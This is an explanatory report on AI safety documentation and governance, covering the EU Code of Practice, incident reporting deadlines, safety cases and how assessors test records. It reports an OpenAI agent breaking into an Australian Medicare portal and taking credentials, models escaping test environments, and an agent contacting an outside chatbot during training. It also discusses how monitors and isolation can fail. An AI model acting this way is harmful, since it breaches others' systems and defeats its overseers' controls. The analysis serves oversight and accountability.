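Signatories must normally give the independent evaluators who test a model after release free access to both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators need both because a model that refuses to help with an attack may be able to help once someone removes its safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

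Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after it puts the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been materially weakened. The assessment covers adequacy (whether the framework suits the risks of the signatory's models now and over the next 12 months) and adherence (whether the signatory has followed it). The late evaluations that Anthropic reported in 2024 were a failure of adherence, and its unmeasurable safety buffer was a problem of adequacy. The signatory must explain any breaches and plan how to prevent more. Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

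Measure 7.6 covers the Model Report. A signatory must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Examples include:

- One of the conditions that the signatory named in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
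- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better tests, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The difference makes sense because a company can postpone its own update but not a new jailbreak. But the extra time applies only to the report. If the risk has become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to deal with it before proceeding.

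A signatory must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk, or if a more capable model will reach the market within a month. The last exception could leave a gap in reporting if the launch falls through, as OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra did.

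#### Serious incidents

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Harm | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
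| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code doesn't explain why a cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death. Presumably the deadlines depend on how quickly the harm can spread rather than how severe it is, since other organisations may still be able to protect themselves from a continuing attack.

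A signatory must file a report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report can omit the root cause but must note what the signatory doesn't yet know. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These duties can apply to harms too small to count as systemic risks. For example, if a user of the medication service died after taking the weekly tablet every day, a company covered by the Code would probably have ten days to report the death.

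A company that never looks for incidents will rarely become aware of one, so the deadlines might never start. The Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to review sources such as media and police reports, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it found a way to run its own commands on the server. It retrieved internal files and credentials, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

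The agent was not deployed in the usual sense, so the parts of NIST's framework on deployed systems did not clearly cover it, although it was acting on the live internet. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach in "internal training and evaluation". The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

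Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

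Some reporting rules had deadlines that would have fallen much earlier than 10 September, but none of them clearly applied.

| Rule | Deadline | Due date, counting from 12 August | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Debatable |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Generally 15 days | 27 August | No; it covers high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 27 August | Probably not; the breach injured nobody and seems not to meet the other criteria |
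| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No; it starts in January 2027 |
| NIST's framework | None | None | Voluntary |

The EU case is debatable because the Code's reporting commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", while the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The breach would also have to count as serious, even though it happened outside the EU and exposed no medical records.

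If the five-day deadline had applied and OpenAI had met it, the report would have arrived 24 days earlier. During those days the portal still had a flaw that other attackers could have used. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code doesn't require a signatory to notify the victim. A 72-hour duty to tell Services Australia would have cut the 83-day delay by only 26 days. Detecting the breach when it happened could have cut another 54.

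OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Such a delay would have been harder to justify under the Code's staged reporting, which allows an initial report to be incomplete. Waiting also didn't make the first account reliable. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but 18 days later it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

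A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learnt of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two other affected agencies only on 18 and 24 September.

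OpenAI has since promised an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it will report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Ten practices for incidents involving AI agents

Several other developers also reported that their models had escaped from test environments that summer. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*.

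The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The Medicare breach fits this definition. A wrong dose from the chat service does not, because the model was answering the question it received. If an attacker tricks an agent into leaking records, that does not count either, because the agencies treat the attacker's message as an instruction.

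The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Most do seem to apply, though they have greater drawbacks when customers depend on the agent.

| Stage | Practices | Use with a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | A short list of permitted websites suits an agent that orders from one pharmacy, but not one that browses the web for its users |
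| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Useful, but the activity includes users' private data |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Useful, but a shutdown interrupts the service |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Useful, but customers may need a backup in the meantime |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Useful, and customers may be among the affected parties |

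Practices 3 and 8 address the two longest delays in the Medicare case, OpenAI's failure to notice the breach and its slowness in telling Australia. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress the same month that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for researchers to read. The agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

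NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May, a month before the Medicare breach. At the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company that reports an incident to a regulator may therefore still leave other developers unaware of it.

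Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned in the NIST (2026) programme that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident response plans. In his slides, Saul (2026) advised teams to write down beforehand how each system fails and what drift in it looks like. He also recommended preparing a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing.

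The findings appeared in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, including an update to the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, better collection of evidence, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. The hospital dosing tool shows why responsibilities need to be clear. A nurse may notice a wrong dose, while the firm that sells the tool holds the logs and the model's developer can find the cause. The error will go unreported if each of them assumes that another will report it.

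## The kinds of documents and what each one records

An investigator would need the firm's logs and the developer's test reports to find out why the hospital's dosing tool gave a wrong dose. The developer's safety framework would hardly help, because it describes the company's general plans and doesn't record what the tool did on a particular night. The table sorts the main documents by what they record.

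| What it records | Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Safety framework | Safety and legal staff, before the releases it governs | Staff, regulators, the public | Whether anyone followed it |
| Intentions | Plan | The team that owns the risk, before the work | The people doing the work | Whether they did it |
| Judgements | Risk register | Risk staff, continuously | Managers | Whether the estimates are right |
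| Judgements | Decision record | The person who decides, at the time | Successors, auditors | Whether anyone carried out the decision |
| Judgements | Safety case | Safety staff, before a release and after changes | Whoever approves the release | Dangers its authors didn't think of |
| Actions | Change history | Engineers or their software, at each change | Engineers, investigators | Whether the change reduced harm |
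| Actions | Logs | Software, as events happen | Engineers, investigators | Events that nobody set it to record |
| Actions | Staffing and training records | Managers, as staff join, train or move | Auditors | Whether people worked well |
| Results | Test reports | Testers, after each test | Whoever approves the release | Behaviour in situations outside the test |
| Results | Monitoring data | Software and reviewers, during use | The team that owns the risk | Harm that happens outside the service |
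| Disclosures | System card | The developer, at release | The public | What the developer left out |
| Disclosures | Summary of the Model Report | The signatory, after the full report | The public | The details it removed |
| Disclosures | Instructions to downstream developers | The developer, when it supplies the model | Firms that build on the model | Whether those firms follow them |

The last group, disclosures, overlaps with the others because a document's readers determine whether it is a disclosure. For example, OpenAI disclosed a judgement when it announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A single document can also mix several kinds of record. If an engineer writes "filter on since 9:40, works fine" in the change history, the entry records both the action of turning on the filter and the opinion that it works.

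A developer's published intentions can go out of date without any visible sign. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety rules. Until it appears, readers of the old version can't tell which parts OpenAI still intends to follow.

Logs can show delays that may not be apparent from a policy. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes an OpenAI agent that managed to send a question to an external chatbot during training on 20 September. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the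 time people take to decide on the order, which probably accounted for most of the delay in September.

### Risk registers and decision records

A risk register is a list of known risks, usually with each one's likelihood, severity, owner, response and current status. Its main weakness is that people overwrite it. In the medication example, the register would have listed about 300 wrong doses a month in May. The new weekly tablet raised the number to 800 in June, and it fell back to 300 once the company directed questions about the tablet to the leaflet. A manager who opened an overwritten register in August would see only the 300, not June's increase. Keeping the old entries with their dates prevents this and takes almost no effort.

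Unlike a register, a decision record shows who made a decision, what evidence they used, which options they rejected and when they will review the decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a record of only the final decision would not show whether it had done so. The record should therefore include the original recommendation and the reasons for any departure from it.

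### The Model Report

The Model Report required by the EU Code of Practice combines most of these records in one document. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text of the relevant rules.

| Measure | What the signatory must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, abilities and tendencies; its versions and expected uses; the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (its standing instructions) |
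| 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; how the company decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | The risk analysis and all relevant test results; the risks with mitigations and with the model's abilities fully drawn out; all safety and security mitigations; mitigations intended for models developed over the next six months |
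| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers; if no outsider evaluated the model, the reasons |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risk, such as a far more efficient design or a model whose reasoning people find harder to read |

The conditions in Measure 7.2 are useful only if someone can tell when they have been met. "If attackers become more skilled" is too vague, because attackers are always becoming more skilled. Staff could check each week for a more specific condition, such as "If a published jailbreak gets answers to more than three of our 50 test questions."

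Comparing the risk with and without mitigations shows how much the decision depends on them. In the medication plan, the filter reduces wrong doses from about 1,200 to 300 a month. A reader who saw only the lower figure might not realise that a single software fault could add 900 wrong doses a month.

For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the signatory from choosing the most flattering examples. The signatory must also provide any other transcripts that materially affect its understanding of the risk. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but too few to check the grading. If 10% of the outputs were graded wrongly, five samples would include at least one of these mistakes only about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance would be 99.5%.

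The Code requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, but for security mitigations they need only explain how these meet the company's security goal. Outside security reviews, which Measure 7.4 covers, may provide some of the missing information.

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still send an interim version with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5 straight away. Until the full report arrives, the Office may have the signatory's argument for accepting the risk without the full test results that support it.

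A signatory's own rules may differ slightly from the Code's. The Code excuses a company from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. OpenAI's public summary includes the same exception but requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Read literally, this would exempt a model that had become more deceptive but not more capable from the regular update. OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk is materially weaker, so a serious change in behaviour should still lead to one.

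### Records kept for later

The Model Report contains few records of actions. Those mostly stay with the company, and Measure 10.1 determines which ones it must be able to produce. Signatories must keep up-to-date, detailed descriptions of four things for the AI Office to request:

- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows
- the evaluations and their results
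- the safety mitigations

Signatories must also keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk. If they rely on a particular best practice or a more innovative method, they must be able to justify that choice. For example, a company that replaced a standard filter with one of its own design would need a record of its reasons.

The signatory doesn't have to store the decisions and justifications in one place and may compile them when the Office asks. This saves work, but it's risky for a company that makes decisions in a chat program that deletes messages after 90 days. If the Office asked in 2029 about a decision from 2026, the company would have to rely on what people remember.

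Companies must keep documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. This requirement appears in Measure 10.1 between the four descriptions and the passage on key decisions, so it may not apply to both. A cautious company would keep everything for at least ten years.

| Rule | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, evaluations and safety mitigations | 10 years from release |
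| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information on serious incidents | 5 years from the record or the incident, whichever is later |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years from release |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | 6 months, unless other law sets a different period |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of what a developer published with redactions | 5 years |
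| NIST's framework | None specified | None |

The gap between six months and ten years could matter to a patient. Suppose the dosing tool sets her dose slightly too high and the kidney damage becomes apparent two years later. The firm would still have its pre-launch test report, but it might have deleted the log that showed which dose the tool recommended and which version was running. Keeping the logs longer also increases the risk that somebody steals the health data in them. One compromise is to keep the dose, the software version and a coded reference to the prescription, and delete the rest of the patient's details sooner.

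### Technical files, applicability statements and transparency reports

Once the postponed duties take effect, the firm that sells the dosing tool will need the technical documentation described in Annex IV of the EU AI Act. The firm must prepare it before the tool goes on the market and keep it up to date, mainly for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The documentation covers the tool's purpose and design, the data used to develop it, human oversight, the risk management system under Article 9, changes over the tool's lifetime and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It also includes test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign, so an investigator can identify whom to question.

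Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be built so that it can record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. If the dosing tool runs on the hospital's own servers, the firm may never see the logs, even though it built the logging.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a Statement of Applicability. An organisation goes through the standard's list of controls, decides which ones it needs, adds any that are missing, and justifies what it includes and excludes. The exclusions are the most informative part. If the medication company left out a control on reports from outsiders because "users rarely contact us", a reader could object that a pharmacist contacted the company in June. The statement records which controls the organisation considers necessary,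 but a customer can't learn from it how well any of them work.

California's SB 53 has the most direct publication requirement, under which every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their frameworks. Developers can include this information in a system card, the document many already publish at launch to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

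OpenAI treats the EU Model Report and the Californian transparency report as one document with two names, and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or similar reports. But the EU version goes to a regulator almost unredacted, while the Californian version is a public summary, so the company presumably needs at least two texts even if the underlying assessment is the same.

### How a safety case is built

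A safety case explains why a set of test reports adds up to an acceptable risk, which the reports alone may not do. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in such industries begin the case when they start to develop a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They often draw the argument as a diagram.

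Many safety cases for AI consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes. An argument here is the rule for inferring a larger claim from the evidence or from smaller claims. For the medication service, the main claim could be that users receive no more than about 300 wrong doses a month.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
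|---|---|---|
| Users ask at most 1,000,000 medication questions a month | Server logs | A newspaper recommends the service |
| At most 0.12% of unfiltered answers contain a wrong dose | Pharmacists' review of a random sample | The developer updates the model |
| The filter stops at least 75% of wrong doses | The launch test, in which it stopped at least 315 of 400 | Real questions differ from the test questions |
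| The filter checks every answer | Known wrong doses sent through the website and the app each day | Slow checks time out on busy evenings |
| Staff will notice and act if any of this changes | Monthly samples and the on-call rota | Nobody reads the pharmacists' messages |

The main claim follows from the first four by multiplication: 1,000,000 × 0.0012 × 0.25 = 300. Writing out the calculation shows how much the total depends on each claim. If the filter is missing from the phone app, which handles 40% of questions, the fourth claim is false and the total rises to 660. Small errors also multiply. If the number of questions, the error rate and the share of errors that gets past the filter are each 20% higher than claimed, the total is about 518.

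For other risks, a developer may make an inability argument, which claims that its model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. This is the simplest case to make because the developer doesn't have to show that any safeguard works, but it fails once the model becomes capable of the harm. After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak for serious cyberattacks, so any safety case for releasing Astra had to rest on the safeguards.

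The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues also relies on safeguards. One claim is that the safeguards are strong enough at release, and another is that the developer will correct any later decline in time. At release, the evidence for the second claim is bound to be weaker, because part of it is a promise about future work. A reader of any safety case should look for places where the developer uses an intention to support a claim about the present.

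In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before further frontier training. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases as part of the company's approach. A model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff and from there to the public.

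Reviewing each stage separately makes sense because a safety case applies to a particular use in a particular setting. 日本時事新聞 reports that in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. Staff who later use the model at work give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Evidence that the model can't escape from its isolated environment is then nearly useless, and the company needs evidence about how the model behaves when it could do damage. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour before giving it this access, partly by replaying records of past coding work inside the company.

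OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. In a safety case, this argument needs evidence that the layers fail independently. If isolation fails in 1% of attempts and monitoring misses 10% of escapes, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past both. But if the same method breaks isolation and disables the monitor, the figure is closer to one in 100.

### What Anthropic recorded about Claude Opus 4

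Three Anthropic documents from 2025 concern the same model, Claude Opus 4, and record quite different things about its mitigations.

The system card, published at launch in May 2025, reports that early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic traced this partly to a set of training examples that it had made to prevent the problem but accidentally left out. It reported that later training had largely fixed the behaviour. A plan would have listed those examples as a mitigation. Only behavioural tests or a record of what went into the training run could have revealed that they were missing.

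A second report, issued with the launch, described the safeguards Anthropic had switched on against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, a bug bounty and more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic stated that it was acting as a precaution and had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards. The report mainly records actions and judgements, and it gives much more detail about which measures exist than about how often each one fails.

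In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot risk report on whether its models might sabotage work or otherwise act against the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe in this way was very low but not fully negligible. The report resembles a safety case because it argues for an overall conclusion from the models' apparent goals, their limited abilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers can see where the reviewers questioned the reasoning, which system cards rarely show.

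A system card usually covers one model at its release. Anthropic's Risk Reports are published regularly, and each can cover the threats, the models' abilities and the mitigations in force, so they are the better place to look for changes to a safeguard after launch.

### Publishing details or keeping them secret

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, customers compare products and other developers copy a good safeguard. It can also help people who want to defeat the safeguard, but that danger depends mostly on whether the risk involves an adversary. Nobody is trying to get a wrong dose out of the medication service, so the company could publish its filter's error rates, test method and known blind spots with little danger. It should keep the test answers private, even from its own engineers.

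Details matter more with weapons. In the earlier misuse example, the safeguards raised the time an attacker needed from eight weeks to 17, and 30 people were willing to persist that long, compared with 25 who would attack without any model. If a published description of the classifier's weak points saved an attacker three weeks, and 50 people were willing to spend 14 weeks, the model would add 25 serious attempts instead of five.

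Cryptographers have long replied to this that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They design ciphers so that only the key has to stay secret, and they distrust any system whose designers hide the method. This reply applies only partly to AI safeguards. A classifier has no key that its owner can change after a leak. Attackers want to know which requests it fails to recognise, and it will probably always fail on some. But a developer that relies on keeping those failures secret will eventually be disappointed, because attackers can find them by trial and error.

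It therefore helps to decide detail by detail what to publish. The public learns a great deal from knowing that a filter stops 75% of attempts, and an attacker learns almost nothing he couldn't find out from a few tries. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers far more than the public, at least until the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data falls in between. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte file, and at one megabyte a second he would need more than 11 days. Other companies can adopt the idea if it is published, but a thief who knew the exact speed that triggers an alarm could stay below it.

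Both the EU Code and SB 53 try to separate these readers. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove details that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a summary of a Model Report must still describe the results and mitigations at a high level. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

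SB 53 also allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, among other reasons. Its main advantage over the Code is that the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. The Code has no such rule for its public summaries, so if a summary omits a classifier's failure rate, the public can't tell whether the company withheld the figure or never measured it.

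Another way to reduce the conflict is to let outside experts read the secret version. The assessors that OpenAI invited in November 2026 work in a secure environment at the company, under rules on publication and on how much time OpenAI has before disclosure. Such arrangements can protect a safeguard while someone independent examines it. They work best when the assessors can publish their conclusion even if the company dislikes it, because the public can't check the details and must rely on that conclusion.

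## When documents show that a strategy was applied

After reading all of a company's records, an assessor still has to judge whether the company did what the records describe. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, adopt the same plan to reduce wrong doses. In identical September reports to their safety committees, both state that the filter has run since 3 March and that pharmacists have read 10,000 answers every month, finding no more than six wrong doses each time. Alder did all of this. Birch switched the filter on for a demonstration, turned it off because it slowed the service, and had one employee make up the monthly counts.

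Alder and Birch have identical plans and reports, so the assessor can't use these to tell the companies apart. She needs a record that Birch probably wouldn't have, or that would look different at Birch, such as a server log of withheld answers. Alder's filter stops about 900 wrong doses a month and also withholds some safe answers, so its log has well over a thousand entries for each month since March, while Birch's has entries for only one day.

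The strength of such a record depends on the ratio

L = P(record if the company did the work) ÷ P(record if it did not)

The assessor multiplies her earlier odds by L. Suppose she starts at even odds, and 95% of companies that did the work would produce a satisfactory report, as would 90% of those that didn't. L is then about 1.06, and after reading a satisfactory report she should be only 51% confident that the company did the work. If instead 95% of the companies that did the work would have a full log but only 5% of the others would, L is 19, and seeing a full log should raise her confidence to 95%.

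A reviewer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several records only if the records are independent. Starting from even odds that the strategy was applied, two independent records with a likelihood ratio of 4 each raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If somebody copied one record from the other, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Even a long file may contain only one independent record, such as an engineer's email repeated in five documents.

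### Tests for evidence of application

People should record their work as they do it. Someone who writes in September about a test in February knows how things turned out and may misremember. If all of Birch's monthly reviews were saved within the same hour in September, the assessor should ask why, though the company may only have moved its files. A company can prevent this doubt by sending an outside party a digital fingerprint of each file every month. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file, so the company can later prove that the file existed that month without having revealed its contents.

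A record should also be specific. "Filter tested, passed" could describe any filter, whereas "22 February, version 2.3, stopped 322 of 400 wrong doses; 41 of the 78 misses concerned children's syrups" gives the assessor details to compare with other records, such as whether version 2.3 existed on that date. Real results also vary. If a working filter misses an average of three wrong doses in each monthly sample, the probability that twelve monthly counts all fall between two and four is only about 0.3%, so a year of such steady counts would suggest that somebody invented them.

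An assessor should be able to trace the records from a risk to a measure, a test and a decision, and back again. Working forwards, she finds risks that nobody acted on. In the medication example, she would trace the community pharmacist's message of 9 June to a feedback inbox and find no further record of it. Working backwards from a decision, she may find that a manager relied on a test of an older version when approving a filter.

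A record is better evidence if it is hard to fake. A signature takes almost no effort, but inventing 10,000 separate verdicts that agree with the server logs, the staff rota and the payroll would once have taken nearly as much work as producing them honestly. Language models can now quickly write long, detailed and plausible documents, so detail alone is weaker evidence than it was. Agreement with records that the company doesn't control, such as an outside tester's invoices, has become more valuable.

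Finally, someone with no stake in the result should be able to check the record, using a test that a dishonest company could fail. Rereading 100 of the answers that Alder's pharmacists marked as safe would be a weak test. The filter had already removed most of the wrong doses, so even if the pharmacists had read nothing, there is about a 97% chance that the assessor would find no wrong dose in the 100 answers.

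### The weakest link in the medication records

The table lists the records for the wrong-dose filter, from the original risk to the decision in July. The last column gives a way each record could exist, or look satisfactory, even if the work it is meant to prove was not done.

| Step | Record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A review that found about 1,200 wrong doses in 1,000,000 answers | Someone copied the rate from another service |
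| Test | Results for 400 wrong doses on 22 February, with the filter's version | Engineers had adjusted the filter to those answers |
| Measure | An entry in the change history: filter on for all users, 3 March | Someone switched it off an hour later |
| Operation | A log of every withheld answer since March | Difficult to fake, because each entry has to match a user's conversation |
| Monitoring | The pharmacists' monthly count of wrong doses | One person wrote down a number |
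| Decision | The revised plan of 6 July, with reasons and a name | The count behind it was wrong |

The monthly count is the weakest evidence, because it looks better when the pharmacists do less work. They have an average of 31 seconds for each answer, so they may be tempted to skip some. Suppose they read only 1,000 of the 10,000 answers but report their count as if it covered them all. If the filter has failed completely, they should find about one wrong dose instead of 12. Their chance of reaching the alarm level of seven falls from about 95% to one in 4,000, so the safety committee would almost certainly see a good result despite the failure.

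Airport security services also can't tell from a day without detections whether a screener was paying attention. Some project images of weapons onto the X-ray screens and record whether the screener reacts. The company could likewise have someone outside the pharmacists' team plant 20 known wrong doses in each monthly sample. Pharmacists who read everything and recognise 90% of errors would find about 18, while those who read only a tenth of the sample would find about two.

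The planted errors also help to correct the count of real errors. If the pharmacists find 15 of the 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones, so if they find three real errors, the sample probably contained about four. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate for one month, but the company can combine the results over a year.

### Whether documentation replaces safety

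Critics object that documentation duties produce paperwork in place of safety. Their argument can be set out as follows.

1. Staff who write records have less time to reduce risks.
2. A regulator can check whether a document exists more easily than whether a system is safe.
3. Companies put their effort into whatever regulators check.
4. A company can produce good documents without making its system any safer.
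5. Documentation duties therefore improve the documents and leave the systems as dangerous as before, or more so.

Documentation takes staff time, and some documents take much more than others. Software writes logs with almost no staff time, whereas a Model Report takes specialists away from other work. If the chief pharmacist spends five hours a month writing up 85 hours of reading, documentation adds about 6% to the reading time.

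US bank regulators seem to share the worry about what examiners check. They issued a rule in August 2026 because, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, they consider it critical that examiners and banks put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The rule suggests that the regulators thought examiners were not already doing this well enough.

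A commentary in American Banker uses three cases to argue that good documents can coexist with bad conduct. Enron had a risk committee, Arthur Andersen had quality controls and WorldCom had internal audit, but according to the commentary, these controls were not designed to challenge anyone. WorldCom doesn't fit this argument well, because its internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002. They traced billions of dollars of ordinary costs that accountants had recorded as investments. The false entries had amounts and dates, which helped the auditors find them and question the people responsible.

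Even with all four premises, the conclusion depends on what kind of document the regulator accepts. A company that cared only about money would fake a record if

F + c × P < W

where F is the cost of faking it, c the chance of getting caught, P the penalty and W the cost of the real work. Suppose that reading the monthly sample costs $10,000, inventing the count costs $500 and the penalty is $1 million. Faking is cheaper as long as the chance of getting caught is below 0.95% a month. Planting errors in the sample raises that chance considerably, and then the cheapest way to get a good record is to do the reading. Few companies calculate this coldly, but an overworked manager faces much the same incentives.

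Defenders reply that records let people detect failures and see who made each decision. Because Anthropic had written down a deadline, it could report that its evaluations were three days late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach 54 days afterwards by searching records of its past runs, and might never have found it without them. A manager whose name is on the decision to accept 300 wrong doses a month also has a personal reason to check the figure.

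According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, California built SB 53 on this reasoning. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The case for relying on records depends on that capacity for evaluation, because records reveal problems only if someone examines them.

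The critics are therefore mostly right about duties that a company can meet by stating its intentions, which include much of what SB 53 requires of a safety framework, but mostly wrong about logs, test results and signed decisions. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to compare accidents at similar developers with and without such duties, and the laws are too new for that.

### Studies of promises and practice

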